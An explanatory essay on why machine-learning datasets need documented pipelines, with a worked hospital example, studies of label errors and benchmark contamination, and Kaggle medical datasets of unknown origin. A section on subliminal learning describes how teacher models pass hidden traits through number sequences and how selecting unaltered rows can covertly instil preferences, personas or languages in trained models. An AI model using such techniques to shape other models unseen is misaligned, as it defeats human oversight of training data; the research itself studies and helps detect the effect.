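# Documentation of Data Pipelines as a Condition for Trustworthy Machine-Learning Datasets

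## How a machine-learning dataset is made and what it means to document it

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A dataset is a collection of those examples, such as a table, a folder of images or a body of text. Each example often has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Developers train a model on one part of the dataset and test it on another. The people who build the model often did not help make the dataset.

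A data pipeline is the sequence of steps from the source to the released dataset: collection, filtering, cleaning, labelling, preprocessing, splitting and release. Dataset documentation is any record, for people or machines, of how a dataset came about, what it contains, and what it is and is not fit for. Many researchers hold that a dataset deserves trust only if such a record exists. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) quotes Hutchinson and colleagues, who ask how anyone can trust AI systems while understanding so little of the processes behind their data. Bhardwaj and colleagues think part of the problem is that working with data takes tacit skill, and that the field undervalues this work relative to model performance.

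### A hospital dataset from collection to reuse

The hospital in this example is invented, but its problems are common. It has two sites and wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge for a reason that better care could have prevented. A small team builds a table with one row per hospital stay. The columns hold the patient's age, sex, ward, blood pressure and creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function). The last column is 1 for an avoidable return and 0 otherwise.

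The team begins collection by exporting four years of stays from the electronic record system. The smaller site, which serves an older and more rural population, kept paper charts for the first two of those years, and the team decides not to type them in. The finished table has no column for the site, so nobody can tell from the rows that those patients are missing.

Filtering means choosing which of the collected records to keep. The team drops every patient who died within 30 days of discharge, reasoning that a dead patient cannot be readmitted. That is defensible, but it removes many of the sickest people, and the resulting table does not show that anyone was removed.

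In cleaning, the team removes or corrects records that it judges wrong, duplicated, incomplete or unwanted. For example, an analyst might take impossibly high-looking creatinine values for typing errors and delete every row above a cut-off. This removes some real typing errors, but also patients with kidney failure whose values really were that high. A later reader can't tell from the remaining values, which all look plausible, that these patients were removed.

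In annotation, people or models label data according to instructions. Here two nurses read the charts of the patients who came back and mark each return as avoidable or not. Under their written instructions, they choose "avoidable" when in doubt, and the senior nurse settles disagreements. The table stores the label as a single digit per stay, so it doesn't distinguish obvious cases from ones the nurses argued over.

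Preprocessing turns the retained data into the form that a model receives. The team replaces ages with ten-year bands and fills each missing blood pressure with the median of the others. The age bands are visible in the finished data, but the filled-in blood pressures look the same as measured ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a real example, using a public dataset of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic. Six cells were empty: four counts of major blood vessels and two results of a thallium scan. The authors filled each with the most common value in its column. This raised the completeness score from 99.9% to 100%, although the clinic never recorded the six added values. The authors considered dropping the six records equally defensible.

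Next the team randomly assigns each stay in the table to a training part or a test part. A patient with three stays can end up in both, so the model is tested on people whose other stays it was trained on. *Data Quality Awareness* (Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, 2026) counts the strict separation of training and test data as a separate dimension of data quality. Breaking that separation, which is called data leakage, inflates the test score, and the model then does worse in real use than it did on the test. Splitting by patient would have avoided the problem, but the released table has no patient numbers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the team split by stay or by patient.

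At release, the team removes names, patient numbers and dates and puts the file on the hospital's website. A month later somebody notices that two ward codes are swapped, corrects them, and uploads the new file under the old name. Early and late users now have different tables, and neither file has a version number. *Data Provenance* (Buneman and Tan, 2018) describes the same problem in scientific databases, where a cited link leads to the newest version instead of the one the person citing it used.

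Then other people reuse the data. An insurer downloads the table and reads the last column, where nurses had judged the quality of care, as a measure of how ill each patient was. It merges the table with one from another hospital and publishes the result under a new name. The merged table keeps the nurses' ones and zeros but doesn't record that the insurer reinterpreted them. Machine-learning researchers often reuse data for new purposes. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite work by Koch and colleagues showing that researchers take benchmark datasets from the community that built them into others with different tasks.

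### Metadata, provenance and lineage

Suppose that the hospital team had kept notes. Several words compete to describe what would be in them.

Metadata is descriptive information about data, such as the number of rows, the file format, or the unit in which the laboratory reports creatinine. Provenance is where the data came from, including who collected it, when, where, from whom, how and why. For the hospital, this means the record system, the two sites, the four years, and the permission under which the team used patients' charts. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to a family of web standards for such records, defines provenance as information about what and who produced a thing, which people can use to assess its "quality, reliability or trustworthiness".

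Provenance records are a kind of metadata, but not all metadata is provenance. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of an image's size, which describes the image but not its origin. The boundary between the two varies by source. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) lists author and creation date under metadata and reserves provenance for who modified the data and how, whereas most definitions would count the author and date as provenance too.

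Lineage is the chain of transformations that links a released record back to its source. For one row of the hospital table, it would run from the entry in the record system through the filter, the cleaning script and the filled-in blood pressure to the published row. Usage also varies. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) and *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) use lineage as another name for provenance. Darapaneni and colleagues treat lineage as the part of provenance that answers "what happened to this data?", and also include ownership, custody and rights in provenance. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) emphasize origin in their account of provenance, going back to the first creation of a data object.

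The two words are worth keeping apart because people can have one without the other. The insurer may be able to trace every merged row to a row in the hospital's file and still not know who collected the data or whether the patients agreed. The hospital knows both but may have lost the script that filled in the blood pressures.

Database researchers have also given lineage an exact meaning, which Cheney and colleagues set out. The lineage of a row in a query's output is the set of all input rows that contributed to it. Say the hospital team lists every stay during which at least one blood test showed raised creatinine. If stay *s* had two such tests, *b*₁ and *b*₂, the lineage of its row in the list is {*s*, *b*₁, *b*₂}. This set doesn't show that either test would have been enough. Why-provenance does, because it keeps the sufficient combinations separate, as {{*s*, *b*₁}, {*s*, *b*₂}}.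 If the laboratory later withdraws *b*₁ as faulty, the lineage shows only that the row may no longer belong in the list, while the why-provenance shows that it still does, because {*s*, *b*₂} is sufficient.

In practice, a provenance record often covers both where the data came from and how it was changed. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) proposes a record of how, when and by whom the data was collected, the criteria for including and excluding data, and each preprocessing step. Every criterion and step is listed with a person and a date. If the hospital had kept such a record, it would include the creatinine cut-off and the analyst's name.

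### Four kinds of record

Documentation is broader than any of these terms because it can also include reasons and warnings. Separating four kinds of record is useful because they have different sources and fail in different ways.

| Kind of record | An entry for the hospital dataset | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the data | One row per stay; the smaller site appears for two years out of four | Partly a count over the file, partly the team |
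| What was done to it | Rows with creatinine above the cut-off deleted | Scripts and logs, if anyone kept them |
| Why it was done | The analyst took the high values for typing errors | The analyst |
| What the data should not be used for | Any model meant for patients with kidney disease | Someone who knows both the data and the use |

A log of the cleaning script would record the deletion and the threshold but not the reason, which in this case is where the mistake lies. A kidney specialist who reads that the team deleted high values "as typing errors" will see the problem at once, but without that explanation may assume that a doctor had looked into it.

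*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard list of questions for dataset makers to answer. The questions include how many items the dataset contains and whether they are a sample of something larger; what processing was done and whether the raw data was kept; the reasons for any recommended split; and whether there are "tasks for which the dataset should not be used". Sometimes the processing alone rules out a task. For example, text reduced to a "bag of words", a list of which words occur and how often, is useless for any task that depends on word order. More often, makers have to judge uses that do not exist yet, and Gebru and colleagues concede that makers cannot foresee every one.

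No provenance record is complete, and what to record depends on the questions people are likely to ask. Buneman and Tan start from two widely held beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that more provenance is always better, and that recording all of it is impossible. They argue that even a complete record would not settle much by itself, because finding where one value was copied from would mean searching a huge amount of data and code.

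### Fitness for use and trust

The quality of the hospital's table can be judged only against a stated purpose. The usual term for this is fitness for use. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave the idea its standard form for data by surveying people who use data. They asked 137 professionals and business students to list what data quality meant to them, which produced 179 attributes, and then had 355 business-school graduates rate the importance of 118 attributes. Accuracy and correctness rated highest, but the resulting framework also includes "contextual" qualities, such as relevance and timeliness, which nobody can judge without knowing the task. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), an international standard, likewise defines quality as meeting an organisation's requirements "for a specified context".

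The Cleveland heart data are now 38 years old, which Darapaneni and colleagues consider fine for teaching but disqualifying for any clinical use. Dong and colleagues observe that a dataset can be accurate and complete in the traditional sense and still do harm when used to train a model, for example because it records past discrimination. The hospital's table might be good enough for estimating how many follow-up calls the nurses on the main site should plan for, but it would be a poor basis for a risk score in a kidney clinic.

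A dataset can be fit for a purpose even when nobody has good reason to trust it for that purpose. Suppose the hospital team had correctly typed in the paper charts, checked the high creatinine values with the laboratory and split the data by patient. Then the team disbands, its notes disappear, and a copy of the file turns up on a shared drive. The data are sound, so a researcher who trains a model on them will do fine, but she will have been lucky, because she could not tell this file from a botched one.

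In the reverse case, every step is recorded, with names, dates and reasons. The record shows that the nurses ran out of time and labelled the last third of the charts without opening them. The documentation is exemplary even though a third of the labels are worthless, and it gives the researcher a good reason to exclude those rows.

A dataset is trustworthy if a user has good grounds to rely on it for a stated purpose. Sound data alone do not provide those grounds, and even full documentation cannot repair bad labels. The grounds also depend on how honest the record is, and Gebru and colleagues say that they do not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

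Cheney and colleagues explain that people long trusted databases because they were centrally controlled and maintained by presumably competent staff, an assumption that stopped holding once anyone could copy and combine data online. Database researchers began to study provenance in earnest in the later 1990s, after an early paper that the field had to rediscover. Buneman and Tan became interested through biologists on the Human Genome Project, who complained that they were losing track of where their data had come from. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject much later. When Gebru and colleagues circulated their first draft in March 2018, they found that researchers in the field rarely discussed provenance and paid even less attention to documenting how people make and use datasets. Several groups proposed forms of documentation at around the same time, and their names are still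 in use: datasheets for datasets, data statements, the dataset nutrition label, factsheets, model cards and data cards.

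## Why the rows alone cannot show whether a dataset is sound

The hospital's table looked complete at every stage, although the team's decisions kept changing what anyone could use it for. The example illustrates a general claim, that nobody can judge a dataset from its rows alone. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Whether a dataset is fit for a purpose depends on how people selected and altered the data.
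2. Different pipelines can produce exactly the same table.
3. So nobody can tell from the table alone whether it is fit for the purpose.
4. Anyone who relies on the table with good reason therefore needs information from outside it about the pipeline.

Suppose two different histories lead to the same table, and the table is fit for some purpose under one history but unfit under the other. Any inspection of the rows alone gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A faster computer or a better statistical test would not help, because it would still have only the same rows to work from.

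Justified reliance on a dataset requires information from outside the rows, but that information does not strictly have to be written down. A nurse who labelled the charts can rely on her memory, and a colleague can telephone her. Written documentation is the usual source because most users never meet the people who made a dataset, and those people forget things or change jobs.

Nor is documentation ever sufficient, since a record can be false or can honestly describe bad work.

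### One table with two histories

Two tables could match in every cell even if they came from populations with very different outcome rates. For example, a table of 1,000 hospital stays, 500 of which ended in an avoidable return, could come from a heart-failure clinic where half of all patients return, if the clinic exported every stay. It could also come from a general hospital with 25,000 stays and a return rate of 2%, if the hospital kept all 500 stays that ended in a return and drew 500 of the other 24,500 at random. Developers often balance data this way when an outcome is rare, because otherwise a model can be right 98% of the time by predicting that nobody returns.

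A developer trains a model on the file, and the model gives a certain patient an 80% risk of returning. For the clinic, that can be the right figure. For the general hospital it is far too high. The developer can correct it by using odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

corrected odds = predicted odds × population odds ÷ sample odds

A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. The population odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 1/49, and the sample odds are 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1. The corrected odds are therefore 4 × 1/49, or about 0.082. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.082 ÷ 1.082, or about 7.5%.

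Counting stays gives the same answer. Of 100 rows that resemble this patient's, 80 record a stay that ended in a return and 20 record one that did not. The hospital kept every stay that ended in a return but only one in 49 of the others, so those 20 rows stand for 980 stays. That makes 80 returns out of 1,060 stays, or 7.5%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. For a patient with features *x*, the odds of a return are

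P(return | *x*) ÷ P(no return | *x*) = [P(*x* | return) ÷ P(*x* | no return)] × [P(return) ÷ P(no return)]

The first bracket compares how common these features are among patients who return and among those who don't. Sampling by outcome leaves that bracket unchanged and alters only the second one, which holds the overall odds. The correction swaps the overall odds of the sample for those of the population. Its effect varies with the size of the prediction:

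| Risk the model gives | Corrected risk at the general hospital |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the general hospital sends a nurse to everyone whose uncorrected risk is above 50%, it will visit every patient whose risk is even slightly above average. But if it wants to fill 20 places in a follow-up programme with the patients at highest risk, it needs no correction, because the formula never changes the order of the patients. The file can therefore be used to rank patients under either history, but whether it can be used to estimate their risk depends on which history is true.

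To make the correction, the user needs to know the hospital's sampling rule as well as the population's return rate. The formula assumes that the hospital chose rows by outcome alone. Suppose it had instead taken its 500 patients without a return from the day-surgery ward, because those charts were at hand. The model would then partly learn to tell day-surgery patients from everyone else. That would change the first bracket, and adjusting the overall odds would not correct it. "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) asks for the sampling rule, including "specific sampling probabilities" if rows were chosen at random. Users of the popular stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle, a website for sharing data, cannot look the rule up, because nobody can establish where those tables came from.

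Testing the model on rows held back from the same file does not expose the problem. In the held-back rows, too, half the patients returned, and about 80% of those with a predicted risk of 80% did, so the model's predictions look accurate.

Deleting incomplete rows can have a similar effect. Say a hospital has 2,000 patients but blood test results for only 1,000 of them, and an analyst deletes the other 1,000 rows. If the results are missing because the laboratory's machine broke down on random days, the remaining patients resemble the deleted ones, and the hospital has lost only some precision. But suppose doctors ordered the test only for patients who worried them, and 200 of the tested patients returned, compared with 20 of the untested ones. The true return rate is then 11% (220 out of 2,000), while the table shows 20%. Either way, the finished table has no empty cells and looks better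 than the original. Whether the deletion did harm depends on why the results were missing, and Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers to explain why any information is missing.

### The case for inspecting and testing instead

A serious objection is that users should judge a dataset by inspecting the data and testing the model, not by studying the data's history. A model learns only from the rows, so training the same program on two identical files with the same settings produces the same model, whatever the files' history. A record adds only someone's account of what happened, which may be mistaken or flattering, whereas users can see the data and test results for themselves. Similarly, people check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, without asking for the factory's records.

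*SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a plan for datasets of program code. It argues that a descriptive dataset card informs readers but gives them nothing they can audit. Users would instead draw rows at random, run a fixed check on each, and publish the number of failures. A check might test whether a program builds, passes its tests, or has a compatible licence. The count gives a range for the true failure rate, and the dataset passes once the top of that range falls below a limit its sponsors set in advance. The range remains valid however often people look at the running total, so they can stop as soon as the answer is clear. The paper reports no completed audits.

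A check of this kind is better evidence than a maker's assurance when the property is one that each row has or lacks by itself. The rule "keep one in 49" does not describe such a property, because no single row can satisfy or violate it.

The reply is right that identical files train identical models, but whether a prediction is correct also depends on the patients. A model's prediction of 80% can be right at the clinic and more than ten times too high at the general hospital. A user could discover this by testing, as long as the test patients came from the place where she means to use the model. She would therefore still need to know where the test data came from.

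### What inspection finds

Inspection can reveal things that no pipeline record would contain. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for counting and searching text and applied sixteen analyses to ten corpora, the large collections of text used to train language models. They observe that makers typically describe how they built a corpus but not what ended up in it. About half of the documents in two of the corpora, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. The English part of another, mC4, contained an estimated 200 million email addresses. Dolma's developers drew on this work while building their own corpus and found bugs in their code for removing duplicates. A written description of the intended pipeline would have hidden those bugs by listing the duplicates as removed.

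Other findings are hard to interpret without outside knowledge. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile are duplicates, but its builders had repeated some sources on purpose to give them more weight. A user who took the repetition for an accident and removed it would undo that decision. Nearly 1% of The Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long. Elazar and colleagues could explain this because they recognised the source as a collection of mathematics exercises cut to that length. Such clues can rule out some accounts of how a dataset was made. An exact split of 500 and 500, for example, suggests that somebody balanced the table, but it doesn't show how they chose the rows.

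Software can also look for wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets with a method called confident learning. A model predicts each example's label without having trained on that example. The method compares these predictions with the given labels to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each of the others, and flags the examples where the model most strongly predicts a different label. The researchers then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

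The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. The software alone would have been unreliable, since on average only 51% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The confirmed errors ranged from 15 of 100 flagged labels in a set of handwritten digits to 275 of 307 in a set of sound clips. The false alarms included a photograph showing only part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane.

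Confident learning looks for labels that disagree with the pattern in the other labels. If every annotator follows the same odd instruction, it may find few of them. The hospital's two nurses chose "avoidable" when in doubt, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A user who was told about the instruction could decide whether it suited her purpose, but she could not discover it by looking for inconsistent rows.

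RVL-CDIP is a benchmark, a dataset that researchers use to compare models, made up of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so nobody could say with authority whether a given page was a letter or a memo. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote their own criteria and reviewed every page against them. They judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Their criteria appeared about eleven years after the dataset, and other reasonable criteria would give somewhat different figures. The inspection succeeded, but the reviewers first had to write the definitions that the dataset lacked.

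A last kind of inspection compares the data with the model. *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2025) measures how strongly each column differs between the two outcome groups and checks whether the model relies most on the same columns. For 891 passengers of the Titanic, the two rankings of the columns had a correlation of about 0.6. A high correlation is a sign that a model has learned the main patterns in its table. It can't show that the table is sound, because the clinic's file and the general hospital's file would produce the same correlation.

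### Test data have a history too

Builders of web corpora rely heavily on testing. To choose filters for FineWeb, a corpus released in 2024, the company Hugging Face trained small models on differently filtered text and kept the filters that led to better benchmark scores. This works better than guessing which web pages are good, and it doesn't require the history of each page. But the method compares known pipelines, so the builders need to know which filter produced which version of the text. Later users will know which filters performed best only if somebody recorded it.

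The comparison also assumes that the benchmark measures ability rather than memory. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They called a test item "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared word for word in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. For most of the dirty items in that corpus, the correct answer appeared along with the question. They did not measure how much this raises any model's score. Their search misses paraphrases, so the true overlap may be larger.

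Filtering may even add to the problem. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 32.6% of items were dirty in DCLM-baseline but only 11.9% in an unfiltered collection of web pages from January 2025. Xu and colleagues think the likely reason is that DCLM-baseline is larger and is a high-quality selection from a decade of web pages. If good filters tend to keep pages of exam questions, a filter could outperform others partly by letting in more of the test. The collection date also matters. None of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition appeared in the older corpora, but three appeared in the January 2025 collection. The same benchmark can therefore be a fair test for one model but not for another, so users need to know when the developers collected their training text.

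Training and test data can share a source and its peculiarities even when no test item appears in the training data. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from documents that US tobacco companies made public as a result of lawsuits. Larson and Leach report that 92% of the pages carry identification codes from the litigation. A program given only features of these codes could place 69% of pages in the correct one of 16 categories, and a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points without the codes. The test pages carry the same codes, so a model can score higher on the standard test by using them. In addition, 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages.

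Label errors can also go unnoticed in testing. The best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels, so if about a tenth of those labels are wrong, the model must be reproducing most of the errors. Models that look only at the image lost up to 28 points on documents from other sources. Researchers had little chance of noticing this drop, because 29 of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed tested classification only on documents from the same archive. Knowing where the documents came from could reveal a defect that repeated testing could not, because the training and test data shared it. Larson and Leach give the documents' origin in a litigation archive as a reason they first suspected the benchmark.

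### Traits that pass through unrelated-looking data

Language models now write a good deal of the data on which other models train, and experiments since 2025 have shown that such data can have effects a reader would not expect, a phenomenon called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a "student" model on the rest, typically 10,000 examples, without showing it the instruction. When they then ask for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often than it did before training.

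Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-7B for several more animals. For wolves, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9% to up to 50.4% when training and testing both used the model's standard opening instruction, and to up to 97.9% when both used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The effect was also fragile. The share fell to about 13% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen throughout training. They found no effect when they retrained the whole model instead of a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), but the effect does appear with full retraining when the learning rate is tuned and many more examples are used.

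Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they cancelled this shift in the teacher while it generated the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. A direction that stands for cats in one model generally means something else in another, which would explain why teacher and student mostly have to start from the same model. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and in those cases adding the direction by hand usually didn't change the model's answers either.

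Other work also suggests caution. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out that only a few traits transfer, and that training on any data can shift a model's answers to questions like these. Lecture notes from MIT argue that the data amplify tendencies the model already had and do not add new information.

In these experiments, the cat-loving teacher and an ordinary one produce slightly different numbers, so the trace is in the rows, and a good enough method might find it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) present such a method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They prove that, given unlimited unfiltered data, the teacher's original instruction predicts the numbers at least as well as any other instruction, and better under mild conditions. So they search for the instruction that best predicts the data. The instruction they recovered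 named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard search methods never did so in 20 attempts each.

This is encouraging for inspection, but in the number experiments Hu and colleagues ran the search on the same model that had produced the data. An inspector who didn't know which model that was would have to guess, whereas a provenance record would name it. The limitation may not be general, because the method also worked across different models on another kind of data, pairs of better and worse answers.

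*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a way to choose rows from an ordinary dataset, without changing any of them, so that the selection as a whole produces a hidden effect. Models trained on the chosen rows developed particular preferences, took on a different persona, or answered in a language that did not occur in the data. The effect also appeared in models of different designs. A reviewer who read each row would find nothing wrong with it, because only the rule for choosing rows had changed. This is strong evidence that a dataset's soundness depends on how people selected its rows.

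Testing the student can also miss changes, because testers have to know what to ask. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, animals or cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers alone came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated that trait. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite, so a tester who asked only about favourites would have missed the change.

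*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model trained only on its own answers can still acquire a trait through the scores a second model gives them. The researchers detected no transfer when the two models had different base models. A record that listed only the sources of the text would omit the scoring model. All the experiments with open models used small ones, and nobody has shown how often such effects arise by accident in ordinary development.

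### When a test is enough

The reply is still partly right. Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts readmission risk, and its maker kept no records. A doctor runs it for six months without acting on its predictions and has her staff record which patients return. If the model is accurate, about 160 of every 200 patients with a predicted risk of 80% should come back. If the maker balanced the training data and forgot to correct for it, only about 15 will. She can use these results to accept or reject the model without learning anything about its training data.

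The last step of the argument therefore needs amending. To rely on a dataset, a user needs information from outside it, but this can be information about how a model trained on the dataset performs on other cases, rather than a description of the pipeline. Those cases must be independent of the training data, and the user must understand how they were collected. The doctor meets both conditions because the patients are her own and her staff recorded the outcomes. She still relies on knowledge of a pipeline, but it is a short one that she controls.

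Her result applies only to one model, used for one purpose, on patients like those she tested. It does not show that the training dataset is sound. A colleague who trains a different model on the same file, or wants to estimate how common kidney disease is, would have to start again. A test of accuracy also cannot show whether the original patients agreed to the use of their charts.

Tests also reveal little about rare cases. If a model makes no serious errors in 300 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of making none in 300 patients (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. Perhaps only three of the doctor's patients had kidney failure, and the model did well on all three. That is almost no evidence about a model whose maker had deleted every patient with high creatinine. If the maker had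 recorded the cut-off, she would know to test the model on many more such patients before using it on them.

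## Datasets whose origin nobody can establish

The doctor who ran the six-month trial could test the model on her own patients, but many researchers who build medical models have no patients and take both their training and test data from the same public file. Kaggle, which Google owns, is a common source of such files. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Anybody can upload a file.

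Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, was looking for data to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. On Kaggle he found medical datasets with no information about their origin. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) traces two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes, through the medical literature. The team chose these two because both were large, lacked a clear origin and were already used in many peer-reviewed papers. Because of this selection, the study can show how widely undocumented data may spread but not how common such data are, which the team is now investigating in a second study.

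### Nine questions about two datasets

Gibson and colleagues judged both datasets against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what authors should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* contains 27 items, applies to both traditional statistics and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, the form that authors fill in, includes items on the "number and location of centres", the rules for including patients, any preprocessing and quality checks, and a clear definition of the outcome and its time horizon. According to Code & Cure's *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, a podcast episode by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, the items the researchers checked also included the source of the data, the collection dates and the handling of missing values.

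If a dataset's time horizon is unknown, a 1 in a column headed "stroke" could mean that the patient had a stroke in the years after the other measurements, in which case a model might learn to predict strokes. It could also mean that the patient had already had one. Patients often stop smoking or start taking blood-pressure tablets after a stroke, so a model trained on such rows could learn that non-smokers with good blood pressure are at high risk.

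QUT (2026) reported in a statement on the study that both datasets scored 0 out of 9. Gibson and colleagues found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

The rows also looked odd. They included thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, according to *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, an article on Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research. Real patient records have many gaps because clinicians don't weigh every patient or order every test. The show Code & Cure adds that blood glucose was only weakly related to HbA1c, a test that reflects glucose over about three months. Blood glucose is measured at a single moment, but someone with a high value on one test usually has a high value on the other.

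None of these signs is conclusive. An earlier user may have deleted every incomplete row or filled in the gaps, and two real patients can look identical in a table with few columns and rounded values. Gibson and colleagues concluded that they could not verify that either dataset was authentic, and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice. This is a weaker finding than fabrication, but the rows alone cannot support a stronger one. An honest note from whoever first made the files would settle whether the data are authentic.

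### How citation made the data look accepted

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies from 32 countries that had built prediction models from these two datasets. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, and that researchers had built another 11 models into tools for computers or phones. Two of those tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when Gibson's study appeared.

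Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice. According to Retraction Watch, one research team wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These statements do not show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed. Another model appears in a medical device patent owned by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California.

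Peer review did not catch the problem, and each published paper made the next one easier to defend. When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published research, an author of one of the papers replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset and calling it a "commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". Unless at least one of those teams had found out where the file came from, the citations provided no independent check on the dataset, because all 25 articles relied on the same anonymous upload.

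Gibson and colleagues found 86 review articles that cited the models. These reviews give a model's name and reported accuracy with a reference to a journal, so a reader would have to follow the reference to the paper, and then to Kaggle, to discover that the data cannot be traced any further. Barnett described this to Retraction Watch as "a kind of laundering effect". Testing a model on held-back rows of the same file could not expose the problem either, because the model could score well even if none of the patients ever existed.

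By May 2026 Springer Nature had retracted three of the papers, all from its journal *Scientific Reports*, because the authors could not supply information about the provenance or accuracy of their data. The retractions did not depend on proof that the data were false. One of the three was the paper whose author had cited the 25 others. QUT counted seven retractions by July, about 6% of the 125 studies. Elsevier and MDPI, which had published 20 of the papers between them, said they were looking into theirs.

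Kaggle answered that it relies on its users to report metadata and provenance, and that the two datasets do not break its terms of service. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data, which are generated rather than collected, are "entirely legitimate" on the site. The spokesperson said such datasets are intended for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research ...".

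Imaginary patients work just as well as real ones for comparing the speed of two algorithms or learning to fit a model. Some researchers limit themselves to such uses. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses a public table of 1,000 records as a test bed for methods, and states that it cannot establish whether the measurements came from real patients, a simulation or a mixture of the two.

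But the limit works only if users can tell synthetic data from real data, and they could not do so for the stroke and diabetes tables. Kaggle told Gibson that it was working on ways to make synthetic data easier to recognise. Barnett thinks the site's incentives work against this, since it awards rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, whatever their origin.

### Children's photographs and fingerprints

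The stroke and diabetes tables may or may not describe real patients. In two other cases from Kaggle, the images were real but the labels had no sound basis.

In the first case, a developer collected photographs of children from websites related to autism to train a model to detect whether a child is autistic. Nobody had verified the images. A child pictured on such a website may be a sibling or a model in a stock photograph, so the label records little more than the kind of site the picture came from. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports a December 2025 estimate that more than 90 published papers had used the data. A single reviewer exposed the problem at the publication stage. Springer Nature retracted or removed nearly 40 publications. The dataset also included the children's faces without consent, which measuring a model's accuracy would not reveal.

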